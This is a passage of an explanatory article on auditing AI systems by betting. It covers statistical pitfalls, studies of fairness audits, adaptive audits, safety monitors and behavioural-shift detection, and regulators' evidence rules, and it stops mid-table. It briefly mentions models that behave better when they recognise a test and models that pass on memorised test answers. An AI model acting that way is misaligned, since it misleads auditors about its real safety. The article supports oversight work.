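The top row rises by less than 5 points per check because each new p-value reuses all the earlier data. The bottom row never rises because Ville's inequality limits the chance that wealth *ever* reaches $20.

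Testers who peek at their results and then collect more data often do so honestly. According to *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, researchers who add participants and test again often think this is a legitimate way to increase their chance of detecting a real effect. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that peeking does increase that chance, but it also raises the false alarm rate. A tester who uses betting can keep looking without the extra false alarms.

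Medical statisticians have another way to keep p-values valid when researchers check their data repeatedly. Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that a researcher who plans ten checks can keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% by requiring p < 0.0107 at each one. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* notes that he insisted the trial protocol state the number and timing of the checks in advance. But an outsider still has to trust that nobody took an eleventh look. With a bet, the number of looks doesn't matter, so nobody has to verify it.

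A developer might also want to stop a critic's test while she is losing. If a model fails on 3% of prompts, there is a 36% chance that the first 34 all pass, which would leave a tester who backed 3% with 50 cents of her original dollar. The developer could then withdraw access and announce that she had lost half her money. But the reverse of her bet is a fair bet against a failure rate of 3%, so Ville's inequality also limits her chance of large losses if that rate is correct. She has at most a 1 in 2 chance of ever falling to 50 cents, and at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever falling to 5 cents. Losing half her money is therefore weak evidence for the developer, whenever the test stopped.

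### Adding data after a promising start

Chugg and colleagues describe a trial of 50 patients that gives p = 0.1. The researchers had hoped for 0.05, but their boss finds the result promising and pays for another 30 patients. They can't simply calculate a new p-value from all 80. They also can't use the standard methods for combining p-values, which assume that they would have collected and combined both batches whatever the first one showed.

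In a variation on this story, the boss hears only that the result is "promising" and orders the 30 extra patients, then learns that p was 0.1 and cancels them. The trial ends after 50 patients, as planned. Its p-value is still invalid, because the boss would have let the trial continue if the data had been different. This makes ordinary p-values hard to audit, since even an outsider who can count the prompts a tester ran can't observe how many she would have run if the results had been different.

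A bettor who extends a test only has to carry her winnings forward. Suppose the tester in the invented case had money for only 100 prompts and saw 3 failures, which turned her $1 into $3.73. She shows this to a funder, who pays for another 200. If 6 of those fail, she multiplies her money by 13.9 and has $52, the same as if she had planned 300 prompts from the start. If only 2 fail, she ends with 59 cents and has to report that.

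The same problem arises when different laboratories follow up one another's results. Judith ter Schure and Peter Grünwald's *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* simulates a "Gold Rush", in which promising findings attract further studies. A conventional analysis that pools the studies then produces false alarms more often than the intended 5% of the time, and correcting for the average bias does not fully solve this. This will presumably happen in AI safety too, since regulators should order more tests of a model that looks suspicious. Multiplying betting scores lets them order those tests without distorting the evidence.

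### Moving the threshold afterwards

A tester who planned to use the 5% level and then gets p = 0.004 will be tempted to announce that she has rejected the developer's claim at the 1% level. The false alarm guarantee doesn't cover this, because she chose the 1% level after seeing the result.

To see the harm in choosing a significance level after seeing the p-value, suppose a regulator fines developers according to the strength of the evidence against their claims: $20 if a test rejects the claim at the 5% level, $100 at the 1% level and $1,000 at the 0.1% level. If the tester must name one level in advance, a developer whose claim is true expects to pay at most $1, whichever level she names. If she can look at the p-value first and apply the strictest level it meets, the expected fine is $2.70, from a 0.1% chance of paying $1,000, a 0.9% chance of paying $100 and a 4% chance of paying $20.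 Adding stricter levels with proportionally larger fines would raise the expected fine without limit.

Suppose the regulator fines the developer $20 for a betting score of at least 20, $100 for at least 100 and $1,000 for at least 1,000. The fine in dollars never exceeds the score. When the claim is true, the score averages at most 1, so the fine averages at most $1, even though nobody chose a level in advance. Statisticians call this property **post-hoc validity**, and Grünwald has done much to develop it.

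*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes the property as keeping control of false alarms when the level depends on the data. This is true on average, as it is for the fines. But when the tester picks the 1% level, more than 1% of true claims may fail, because she may pick that level only when she already knows the claim will fail.

In the invented case, the tester can choose her significance level after seeing her $52, and can reject the claim at the 5% level, or even at 2%, but not at 1%. The p-value of 0.004 looks stronger but supports rejection only at the level she named beforehand, which is why Ramdas and Wang consider it unfair to compare a p-value directly with one divided by a betting score. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) credits Nick Koning with proving the converse, that any p-value that allows the level to be chosen afterwards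 is one divided by a betting score.

### Passing off a p-value as a bet

A tester could publish 1/p as her betting score, which would turn her $52 into nearly $280. Shafer objects that she could have made this bet only by knowing the outcome, and the average payoff also shows the problem. If the claim is true and p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then 1/p is at least $10 one time in ten, at least $100 one time in a hundred, and so on. Payoffs between $1 and $10 add $2.30 to the average, those between $10 and $100 add another $2.30, and so does every further tenfold range. The average payoff is therefore infinite, while a fair bet averages $1.

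An honest conversion of a p-value has to give a score smaller than 1/p. Shafer suggests 1/√p − 1, which averages $1 if the null hypothesis is true. This formula turns p = 0.05 into $3.47 and the p-value from the 300 prompts into about $16. Shafer admits that the choice of formula is largely arbitrary, and Sander Greenland complained in the published discussion that this one appears to have no justification.

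Any conversion of a p-value into a betting score loses evidence. In *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"*, Vovk (2021) converts a p-value of 0.5% to a score of 13.14 by Shafer's formula, then converts the score back by taking its reciprocal. The result is a p-value of 7.6%, which is no longer significant even at the 5% level. A tester who wants a betting score should therefore place a bet instead of converting an earlier result.

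### Inventing the bet afterwards

Grünwald warns that "e-hacking" is possible, though harder than p-hacking. The crudest way is to make up the bet after seeing the results. After the 300 prompts, a tester could claim that she had bet on exactly those nine prompts failing and the other 291 passing. At fair odds against a 1% failure rate, that bet would have turned $1 into about $19 quintillion. The nine failures would be real and her arithmetic correct, so checking them would not reveal that she made up the bet afterward.

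Nobody would believe her, so a cleverer tester would claim only that she had backed 3%. If she had honestly split her dollar evenly over the four rates considered earlier (2%, 3%, 5% and 10%), she would have ended with $23 instead of $52. In general, picking the best of four bets afterwards can earn at most four times as much as splitting the money evenly among them. A sceptical reader who thinks she chose among four rates can therefore safely divide her score by four, which gives $13. But only the tester knows how many bets she considered.

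Stephen Senn, another of Shafer's discussants, pointed out that gamblers may choose any bet at any time, as long as they pay the stake and have the bet recorded. At a racetrack, the bookmaker has a record of the bet and a reason to dispute a false claim about it. A laboratory's bets lack this check unless it gives them to an outsider before running the prompts.

Registering bets is less restrictive than registering a conventional analysis plan, because the tester has to commit only to her next bet, not to the length of the test or to what she will do after each result. But a tester willing to backdate an analysis plan would backdate a bet too, so a betting score is no better protected against backdating than a p-value with a registered plan.

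### Publishing one winner out of twenty

Suppose 20 testers each stake $1 on an all-or-nothing bet that pays $20 with probability 1 in 20 if the claim is true. If the bets are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one tester wins even though the claim is true. A company that employs all 20 can publish only a winner's report, and everything in that report can be accurate.

An honest calculation counts all the money. The 20 testers put in $20 between them and got $20 back, so their average score is $1 and they have no evidence. Shafer uses this example to explain the Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment that multiplies a p-value by the number of tests. He adds that the adjustment can be unfair if the losing tests were promising. If the bets aren't all-or-nothing, the other 19 testers may have something left, and the average depends heavily on how much. In each row of this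 table, the company could publish the same "$1 became $20".

| What each of the other 19 testers has left | Average of all 20 scores | Product of all 20 scores |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.00 | $0 |
| $0.50 | $1.48 | $0.00004 |
| $1.00 | $1.95 | $20 |
| $1.20 | $2.14 | $639 |

Testers may multiply their scores only if each bet was fair given all the earlier results. In practice, each tester must have used fresh prompts and fixed her bet before seeing how they turned out. In the bottom row, 19 results that were each too weak to publish combine with the winner's result to give strong evidence.

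The 20 testers may average their scores even if they all used the same prompts, because the average is what one dollar would return if it were split equally among their bets. Chugg and colleagues report that when nobody knows how the scores depend on one another, no better method exists, apart from using unequal weights. The testers would have to set those weights in advance. The drawback of averaging is that the combined score doesn't grow as similar results accumulate. Ten scores of $3 average to $3, while multiplying them would give $59,049.

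The testers also have to choose between the average and the product before seeing the scores. Otherwise they would be picking the better of two bets after the fact. If the 20 scores concern 20 different developers, a high average is evidence that at least one developer broke its promise, but doesn't identify which.

Some methods split the data at random, using one part to design the test and the other to carry it out. Vovk notes that two people analysing the same data this way can get very different answers. An unscrupulous tester could keep splitting until she liked the result. Averaging betting scores over many random splits can prevent this, because the average is still a valid score and, with enough splits, any one of them hardly affects it.

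None of this helps if the company hides the other 19 reports, because readers won't know to divide by 20.

### Quoting the peak

A tester's wealth goes up and down during a test, and she may prefer to report its highest point. Suppose eight failures had come at regular intervals during the first 150 prompts, and the ninth on the last prompt. Her wealth would have reached $362 halfway through the test, fallen to $17 and ended at $52. If she reported that her bet had at one point turned $1 into $362, her statement would be true but very misleading.

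One divided by the peak is a valid p-value, because Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $362 to 1 in 362 if the developer's claim is true. But the peak is not a betting score, because its average, like that of 1/p, has no upper limit. According to Shafer, he, Dawid and others showed in 2011 that the same conversions turn either one into a betting score. His formula reduces the $362 to √362 − 1, or about $18, which is less than the $52 she could have reported anyway.

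At the 2020 meeting, Osimani asked in *Betting for Noise* (2020) how the betting approach would deal with researchers who pretend to have stopped earlier than they did. Dawid raised the similar case of someone who tosses a coin many times and reports only the opening stretch with the largest surplus of heads. Shafer offered the conversion as a partial answer, but it works only if the reader knows that the figure is a peak. If the tester leaves the last 150 prompts out of her report, $362 looks like an ordinary final score, and only someone with an independent count of the prompts could tell otherwise.

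### Freedom to choose the bet

Even with an honest, registered bet, the tester's score depends on which higher failure rate she chose to back. If 9 of 300 prompts produce failures, she scores $52 for backing 3% but a tenth of a cent for backing 10%, while the p-value is the same in both cases. Vovk counts this as an advantage of p-values. In the discussion, Dawid made the related objection that users of conventional tests already have to choose among many possible rejection regions, and that bettors face a still harder choice among a "great multitude" of bets.

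In reply to Dawid, Shafer suggested averaging the candidate bets. Chugg and colleagues sympathise with the complaint but answer that other measures also leave analysts with choices, since a single problem often allows several p-values. They concede that statisticians agree more about what makes a good p-value than about what makes a good bet.

The auditor's freedom to choose her bet is most dangerous when she is friendly with the developer. She could bet on a failure rate of 1.1% against the claim of at most 1%. Nine failures in 300 would then turn her $1 into only $1.76, although the model failed three times as often as promised. She would have registered a fair bet in advance, and the developer could announce that an independent expert had bet against its model and barely made a profit.

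Her implied target was about $1.01, the most she could reasonably have hoped for before the test, so she had almost no chance of finding anything. Shafer points out that a bettor's failure supports the claim only if she was so capable, and had so much data, that nobody else could have done better. If a report omits the implied target, readers can't see how weak the bet was.

Ter Schure suggested making the choice less arbitrary by betting on the smallest effect the tester would be unwilling to miss, rather than the effect she thinks most likely. This suits AI regulation well because the regulator could set the failure rate to bet on. If it decided that it must not miss a model that fails on 3% of prompts, every auditor would bet on a 3% failure rate, and neither a timid auditor nor an overconfident critic could change the bet.

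Someone must still decide what to bet about, and that choice can affect the result. Frank Coolen imagined data that match a claim on average but vary more than the claim allows. A bet on the average would tend to support the claim, while a bet on the individual observations would tend to refute it. A developer whose model is usually harmless but occasionally terrible would prefer to bet on the average. Shafer replied that implied targets help testers choose between experiments but don't otherwise help them design one.

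Christian Hennig worried that the betting story encourages scientists to hope for outcomes that make them money, when the hunt for significant results is already one of science's main problems. Shafer answered that scientists *should* try hard to win their play-money bets, and that journals could accept studies with high targets before anyone knows the results. The second point is more convincing, but it relies on a change in publishing rules that journals could also make for conventional tests.

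### Noisy data

Osimani illustrated her concern about noise with a 2013 study of how ovulation affects women's politics, including whether they preferred Obama or Romney. The presumed difference between single and married women was about 20 percentage points. In her example, if the real difference were only 2 points, chance could produce observed differences from about −30 to +30 points because people vary so much.

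Those figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. An observed difference of 20 would have a p-value just under 0.05, so a journal could publish it as significant. A tester who had bet on a real difference of 2 points would have made only $1.46, with a target of $1.02. She could have seen from that target beforehand that the study was hardly worth doing. But a tester who believed in the 20-point effect would have made $7.39, and her target would also have been $7.39. Her report would look respectable, because the bet reveals the noise only if the tester bets on a realistic effect.

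Osimani asked whether the method could account for the prior knowledge that new effects are usually small. Shafer thought ter Schure's ideas might help, but that more formal attempts "would only muddy the waters". He compared them to using a screwdriver as a saw. This is a fair reason to keep the method simple, but readers must then judge for themselves whether a tester's rival hypothesis was plausible.

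### Faults in the test itself

The simplest way to win a bet is to choose a claim that is easy to beat. A developer that wants credit for safety can have its tester bet against "fails on at least 5% of prompts" instead of "at least 1%". If the tester stakes everything on each pass, it then needs only 59 passes in a row, instead of 299, to reach $20. A model that fails on 2% of prompts has a 30% chance of passing all 59. A critic can cheat in the other direction by betting against a claim that nobody made, such as that the model *never* fails. The critic then wins an unlimited amount from a single failure.

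A very large test can also reject a claim that is nearly right. Priyantha Wijayatunga gave the example of an experiment that tested a claimed success rate of 50% and found a rate of 50.018% in 104,490,000 trials. The p-value was below 0.01, and someone who had bet on exactly the observed rate would have made nearly $700, although the difference is too small to matter for most purposes. Shafer's answer is to compare the claim with the implied alternative. If their predictions are so similar that nobody would care about the difference, the study has no value, however much money the bet makes.

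Continuing a test with bad data can make the result worse. Suppose a developer correctly claims that its model fails on 1% of prompts, but the grader wrongly marks 2% of the safe answers as failures. The apparent failure rate is then about 3%, and a tester who bets on 3% will typically turn $1 into roughly $400,000 within 1,000 prompts. Ville's inequality doesn't protect the developer here, because the bet is fair only if the grader records failures at the model's true rate.

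Leaked test cases can favour the developer in the same way. If a model fails on 3% of new prompts but has memorised safe answers to 90% of the test prompts, it will fail on only about 0.3% of the test. A tester who bets that the failure rate is 0.2% rather than at least 1% would typically reach $20 after about 940 prompts. Prompts that don't resemble real use, or that are near-copies of one another, also invalidate the odds. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the score applies only to its behaviour in tests.

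Such errors can be large. Shafer cites research that used databases of medical records to test claims the researchers knew to be true. The tests were supposed to reject such claims at most 5% of the time, but they rejected them about half the time. Betting on the same records would not have removed the distortion, but a bet, like a test, could first be tried on claims with known answers. Before an audit, a regulator could give the grader several hundred answers that experts have judged harmless, and have the tester bet that the grader will mark more than 1% of them as failures. If she makes a lot of money, the regulator should fix the grading before anyone bets against the developer.

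## What happened when AI systems were audited by betting?

Researchers have audited AI systems by betting since at least 2023, mostly in simulations or on old data with known answers. They found large faults with few test cases, and false alarms mostly stayed within the promised limits. But faulty systems passed when the auditor looked in the wrong places.

### Betting that a system is unfair

In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) bet against the claim that a model treats two groups of people alike. In their experiments, the claim was that the model's average prediction is the same for both groups among people with the same true outcome, such as borrowers who would repay.

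Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of reliable borrowers from one group and 50% from another. The auditor repeatedly draws one such borrower from each group and bets 20% of her money on the first. If the model approves only the first, she gains 20%. If it approves only the second, she loses 20%. Otherwise her money stays the same. She would typically need about 300 pairs to turn $1 into $20. If the approval rates were 70% and 50% and she bet 40% each time, she would need only about 73, so halving the gap between the approval rates roughly quadruples the number of pairs she needs.

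A real auditor doesn't know how large the gap is or which group the model favours. Chugg and colleagues therefore use a program that starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after every pair, never risking more than half the money.

They tried the method on models trained on credit, census and health insurance data. The gap between the groups was about 3 percentage points in the credit data and 6 in the insurance data. (The paper gives 1.1 for the census data, which must be a mistake, since two averages between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.)

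For comparison, the researchers repeated a conventional test after each new batch of predictions. Betting almost always detected the unfairness sooner at a given false alarm rate. The conventional test was occasionally faster if the auditor didn't correct for testing repeatedly, but it then flagged fair models as unfair more than half the time. If the auditor halved the permitted error rate with each batch, the conventional test was slower than betting. Betting can also detect unfairness at any point, whereas a conventional test with batches of 1,500 can't detect anything before the 1,500th prediction.

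If the auditor runs out of data before reaching $20, the program draws a random number to decide the verdict. An auditor who has $10 at that point declares the model unfair with a probability of 50%. The draw keeps the false alarm rate within 5%, provided the auditor makes it only once. But it would be awkward in court, where a developer fined because of a random draw would surely appeal. Publishing the $10 instead of a verdict would avoid the problem.

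### Two claims and two records of wealth

A fairness audit compares groups specified in advance. But often the auditor doesn't know where a system fails, so she tries one kind of question after another and follows up wherever the system looks weak. Conventional statistics support few conclusions from such a search, because she chooses the cases for their difficulty and may stop whenever she likes.

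Siyu Zhou, Patrick Vossler and three colleagues deal with this in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* by testing two opposing claims:

- **The model's claim** is that no sizeable subgroup of inputs has accuracy below a set threshold. In their experiments, "sizeable" means at least 5% of all inputs.
- **The auditor's claim** is that within a stated budget of cases, her search will reach failing subgroups and stay on them.

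If she refutes the model's claim, the system fails the audit. If the results refute her own claim, the system passes.

To bet against the claim being audited, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a case from it and bets that the system will get it wrong. Suppose the threshold is 85% and she bets as if the accuracy were 60%. A wrong answer multiplies her money by 2.67, and a right answer by 0.71. If the subgroup's accuracy really is 60%, she will typically reach $20 after about 16 cases. She may switch subgroups after every case for any reason, because if the claim is true, accuracy is at least 85% in all of them and none offers her a favourable bet.

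The auditor will probably lose money while she is learning where the weak spots are. The team therefore divides her dollar among many possible starting times, so that she has some left to bet when she finds one. They also let her change the accuracy she bets on as she learns.

The second record begins only when the budget runs out, and from then on the bets are that the system will get her chosen cases *right*. At odds based on the 85% threshold, someone who bets as if the system is right 95% of the time gains about 12% when it is right and loses two thirds of the money when it is wrong. Reaching $20 takes at least 27 right answers in a row.

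The paper proves that no valid test of the auditor's claim can do better by starting earlier. Suppose she has a budget of 40 cases and has found nothing after 30. She may find a weak spot on the 40th case or never find one, and the first 30 results could be identical either way. If a rule declared a pass at this point in more than 5% of the searches that would never find one, it would do so just as often in searches that were about to succeed, which would break its own 5% limit. An auditor therefore has no statistical basis for passing a system early, however clean the results look.

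### A pass from a weak auditor

The team's main experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. A computer drew right and wrong answers at random with chosen probabilities, without any AI system answering the questions, so the team knew where the fault was. Accuracy in chemistry was between 25% and 40% in the version with the largest fault and between 60% and 77% in the version with the smallest. Accuracy in biology and physics never fell below the 85% threshold. The team ran each setting 100 times, with a budget of 40 cases and a maximum of 250.

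An auditor who knew the fault in advance could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 cases. This is a best case, because audits are normally meant to find faults that aren't yet known. The next best auditor was a program that predicted from each question's wording whether the system would get it wrong, and updated its predictions after every answer. It found faults much more often than auditors that followed a fixed plan, such as sampling equally from every known group of questions.

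The fixed-plan auditors often passed the faulty systems. According to the paper, these passes are mathematically correct because the systems did pass those particular audits, but readers may mistake them for evidence of robustness.

For example, suppose a system answers 10% of questions with 60% accuracy and the rest with 97%. An auditor who samples at random will find that about 93% of the answers are right. Once her budget is spent, a bet on 93% against the 85% threshold would typically reach $20 within about 90 further cases. The report could then accurately state that a bet against the auditor's claim turned $1 into $20, even though the system does badly on a tenth of the questions. A reader would probably take the large score as evidence that the system is good, when it is evidence that her search was poor.

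When the simulated system had no fault, every auditor usually passed it, but the better auditors needed many more cases to do so. They kept finding the hardest questions, and it took longer to show that the system's answers to those were good enough. A quick pass may therefore mean that the auditor missed the hardest questions.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing problems and drug use, from hospital notes. Human experts had already checked its work on 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. Overall, the system agreed with the experts 88% of the time, above the audit's threshold of 83%. A benchmark score of 88% would not have shown that agreement ranged from 58%, for identifying high-priority patients, to 100%, or that 11 of the 28 categories fell below the threshold.

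Over 40 runs, the adaptive program learned to concentrate on the bad categories. The rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the program sampled it was −0.84, where −1 would mean it always sampled a less accurate category more often. Its best version also detected the problem more often and with fewer cases than any other auditor except one who had been told which categories were poor.

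Each category makes up only 3.6% of the comparisons, so no single category meets the 5% minimum for a subgroup to count as a failure. The system fails because several bad categories together exceed 5%. If only the high-priority category had been bad, the claim could have been true, and a hospital that cares about those patients would have had to set a lower minimum.

A pass can show that a system is robust everywhere only if the auditor's method is certain to eventually settle on a failing subgroup whenever one exists. Several known search methods have this property, but the guarantee holds only in the long run, not within a budget of 40 cases. The paper leaves measuring an auditor's quality to future work. When auditors write their own test cases, as red teams do when they attack a system to find its faults, the results describe the mix of cases they thought of, which may differ from what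 users ask.

### Cheaper comparisons and scores

Other papers use betting to save money on evaluation. *GateAudit* (Panda, 2026) adapts a method for checking election results to find the best of several AI agents without running every agent on every task. The program starts with a cheap preview, such as running each agent for a limited number of steps, which makes some results certain. It then bets against the hypothesis that each rival is better than the current leader, completing more runs until it can eliminate the rivals.

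The table shows what share of all full evaluations this took, with a permitted error rate of 5%. The "preview only" column gives the share needed by a program that used the preview but placed no bets.

| Coding benchmark | Agents or models compared | Preview only | Preview and betting | Wrong winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 | 46.3% | 46.1% | 0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12 | 44.3% | 38.3% | 0% |
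| HumanEval+ | 4 | 63.6% | 39.7% | 0% |
| HumanEval+ | 12 | 32.5% | 13.4% | 0% |
| MBPP+ | 4 | 69.7% | 40.5% | 0% |
| MBPP+ | 12 | 52.7% | 20.4% | 0.5% |

The reported saving of 54% to 87% is real, but the share that came from betting varied widely. With four agents on SWE-bench, betting saved almost nothing beyond what the preview saved. With 12 models on MBPP+, it cut the remaining work by more than half. Panda also ran the method live on three kinds of graphics processor. No bet in those runs grew large enough to eliminate a rival, so the savings came from the preview and from continuing unfinished runs instead of restarting them.

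Two of Panda's other findings matter for safety tests. When 2% of the results that the preview had supposedly settled were wrong, the program chose the wrong winner up to 31.5% of the time, even though every bet was fair. Checking a random 150 of those results brought the error rate back to zero. Running the same agents on the same 18 tasks with a different processor also produced a different winner, because tiny rounding differences changed what the agents did. A certificate from such an audit therefore covers only one hardware setup.

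*CELEUS* (2026) describes how to estimate a model's benchmark score by judging only some of its answers. It produces a betting interval like the one for the 300 prompts, so the evaluator may stop at any time. The program picks the questions likely to be most informative and uses a smaller model to guess the results of the others. It reached the desired precision with 54% to 62% fewer judged answers than competing methods. The model being tested must still answer every question, so the method reduces only the work of human or expert judges.

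This design suits ordinary benchmarks better than rare failures. *CELEUS* adds a margin, based on the size of the pool, to extend the result from the available questions to the wider population they came from. With 1,000 questions and 95% confidence, the margin is more than 4 percentage points on each side. Reducing it to half a point, which a regulator would want when checking a promise of 1%, would take more than 70,000 questions. The simple bet on 300 random prompts already gave an interval from about 1.2% to 6.1%, so *CELEUS* would be a poor choice for measuring rare failures.

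Choosing questions cleverly can also backfire. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) simulated tests with 500 questions and compared two ways of building such intervals. They call only one of them testing by betting, but the other multiplies likelihood ratios that also meet the definition of a betting score. No rule for choosing questions was best in every simulation, and choosing them uniformly at random did surprisingly well. A rule designed to make the money grow quickly gave some questions a very small chance of being chosen. The interval then narrowed more slowly, because the bettor had to stake very little to avoid going bankrupt if one of those questions came up.

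In *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026), Cho, Lindon and Kallus consider agents whose decisions nobody can simply mark right or wrong. They asked Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for up to 50 changes each to make a piece of software faster, then timed each change on randomly generated inputs. For every change, they kept one betting score against the claim that it helped and another against the claim that it didn't. They estimated that at least 15% of Opus's changes made the software at least 5% faster, compared with at most 11% of Haiku's. These bounds are correct on average over many repetitions, which is a weaker guarantee than 90% or 95% confidence. The same approach could estimate how many of an agent's actions were safe when each check is noisy.

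### Watching a system after release

A regulator may also need to know whether a model has changed since it was approved. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) imagine a regulator who can send prompts to a deployed model but can't inspect it. Their program gives each prompt to the approved version and the current one, scores both answers for toxicity, and bets that the scores will differ. A small neural network learns from earlier answers how to bet on the next ones.

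They fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. The test detected the change almost 80% of the time even in the versions most similar to the original. It needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes, often a few hundred. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%, but each model had only 24 trials and so no more than one false alarm, which makes the mathematical guarantee better evidence of a low rate than the count.

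The strict form of the test detects any change in the scores, including an improvement. Richter and colleagues add a tolerance for small changes, and the regulator must decide how much change to accept. The regulator also needs continued access to the approved version, which a developer might prefer to retire.

Often there is only a stream of new outputs, with no second version to compare. A bettor who bets on a change from the first day loses money for as long as nothing changes, and may have almost nothing left by the time something does. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues solve this by giving the bettor a new dollar with every observation and raising an alarm when the total gets large enough (*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, 2026).

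This total differs from an ordinary betting score because the bettor receives a new dollar at each observation. A bettor who never staked anything would have $1,000 after 1,000 observations. Setting the alarm at $1,000 guarantees that false alarms come at least 1,000 observations apart on average. A monitoring report that also used dollars would badly mislead a reader who has learned that $1,000 is conclusive evidence. The adaptive auditor avoids this problem because she divides one dollar among her possible starting times.

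Zhou and colleagues tested their monitor on a hospital's AI scribe, which drafts notes of doctors' appointments. They replayed notes from the 60 days before and after a known update in the rheumatology department. The monitor compared notes with a sample of typical earlier ones. A sample of 30 was enough in their tests, although the guarantee is exact only in the limit of a very large sample. Monitors that learned what to measure detected the update much sooner than those with fixed measures.

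In one version, a language model proposed plain yes-or-no questions about what had changed. The answers showed that after the update, doctors less often needed to restructure the drafts or remove unnecessary content. Many rheumatologists agreed that the update had improved the notes. So this alarm, too, had detected an improvement, but someone had to read the explanation to learn that.

Betting can also monitor a single task as an AI agent works on it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) summarises E-valuator, a method published by Sadhuka and colleagues in 2025, which tests the claim that the agent's current attempt will succeed. Another program scores the work after each step, and the wealth is the likelihood of those scores in failed attempts divided by their likelihood in successful ones. An alarm at $20 would interrupt at most 5% of the attempts that were going to succeed. That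 limit is exact only if the operator knows how the scores are distributed. An operator who estimates this from past attempts gets a weaker guarantee. Neither guarantee limits how many failures the monitor misses.

### Who saw the wealth?

None of these papers describes giving a wealth figure to a regulator, journalist or member of the public and asking them what it meant. Nearly all of them used betting to produce some other kind of result: a verdict of unfairness, a pass or fail, an alarm, a winning agent or an interval. Two of the papers include graphs of growing wealth, but as illustrations for technical readers. According to Cho and colleagues, companies already use tests based on betting scores to decide whether to release software updates.

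The closest thing to a user reaction comes from the hospital's AI operations team, which found the monitor with plain-language questions more actionable because it pointed to what had changed and what might need improvement. The team was comparing explanations, so its preference doesn't show whether it would have understood the wealth figures. Zhou and colleagues also thank three staff members of the US Food and Drug Administration for discussions and for acting as stakeholders, but don't report how the staff members responded to wealth figures.

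A pass-or-fail report leaves out much of the information the bet provides. An auditor who stops at $19 and one who stops at 60 cents have both failed to reach $20. If neither claim had been refuted, the adaptive audit would classify both results as inconclusive, even though $19 is a good reason to pay for more testing.

These experiments give a regulator reason to think that betting audits are practical. A few dozen expert judgements can expose a serious fault, and a few hundred prompts can reveal that a model has changed. The experiments provide much less evidence about audits in which someone has an interest in the result. The auditors were mostly programs designed to perform as well as possible, and no developer was trying to hide faults from them or hire a weak auditor.

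The regulator could test the auditor before trusting the passes she gives. It could give her several systems with planted faults, as in the GPQA simulation, and record how often she finds them within her budget. If she passes half of the faulty systems, her pass for a real system should carry little weight, however much money the bet against her claim has made.

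## Would regulators' rules on evidence accept a betting score?

Existing rules do not rule out a betting score, for reasons that differ by field. Drug regulators have a statistical convention but will consider alternatives that a company agrees with them in advance. Aviation authorities set target failure rates too low for any test to confirm. AI laws require evaluations but set no statistical standard, so a betting score would be about as acceptable as a bare percentage.

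### Medicines: a convention, not a law

A company seeking US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a drug must supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The statute defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the claimed effect, and the definition does not mention p-values.

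The 5% significance level comes from practice. FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) calls it "common" to test at a one-sided level of 0.025, which is half of the two-sided 5% because only a result in the drug's favour counts. An ineffective drug therefore has at most a 1 in 40 chance of passing a trial.

The FDA long expected two pivotal trials by default. An ineffective drug would pass both at most once in 1,600 attempts. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary, both then at the FDA, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency would normally accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data from a related disease or from similar drugs. The law had allowed this since 1997, and according to BioPharma Dive, more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had only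 one pivotal trial. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), thinks the June draft guidance may leave the FDA having to justify any request for a second trial.

A betting score of 40 would match the false alarm limit for one trial, and a score of 1,600 would match the limit for two. But running two trials also protects against design mistakes. The FDA notes that positive results from two different trials can be more persuasive than results from two identical ones, because a hidden flaw is less likely to affect both. An AI tester who reaches 1,600 on a single set of prompts lacks that protection, because one bad grader could have produced the whole score.

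The draft also lets the threshold vary. Suppose only one in ten drugs entering these trials works, and a trial detects 90% of those that do. Of 1,000 drugs, 90 effective ones and about 22 ineffective ones would pass, so about a fifth of the drugs that passed would be ineffective. If half the drugs worked, that share would be under 3%. FDA may therefore demand a stricter threshold when there is little prior reason to think a drug works. It may accept a looser one when a disease is deadly and has no other treatment.

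Even a very small p-value doesn't guarantee FDA approval, because the agency also considers whether the effect matters to patients, how many participants dropped out of the trial and whether other results agree. It would weigh a betting score alongside the same factors.

The agency has already accepted an unfamiliar kind of statistics on these terms. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), another draft, covers analyses that combine new data with a stated prior belief. One such analysis supported the 2022 approval of Rebyota, a treatment that prevents repeat gut infections, by combining its main trial with an earlier one. The draft describes three ways to define success:

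- choose the threshold so that the false alarm rate stays at a set level, typically 2.5%
- use the probability that the drug works, given the prior belief and the data
- weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one.

A betting score fits the first most easily, because Ville's inequality supplies the limit. The second would also require a prior belief. All three require the company to specify its method before the trial, much as a bettor must register her bet.

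### Planned looks already solve part of the problem

Drug trials can stop early without betting, by using planned checks with stricter thresholds like those that Klim McPherson studied. Statisticians call these trials *group sequential*. Instead of McPherson's single threshold, a widely used scheme that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979 has a different two-sided threshold for each of five checks:

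| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
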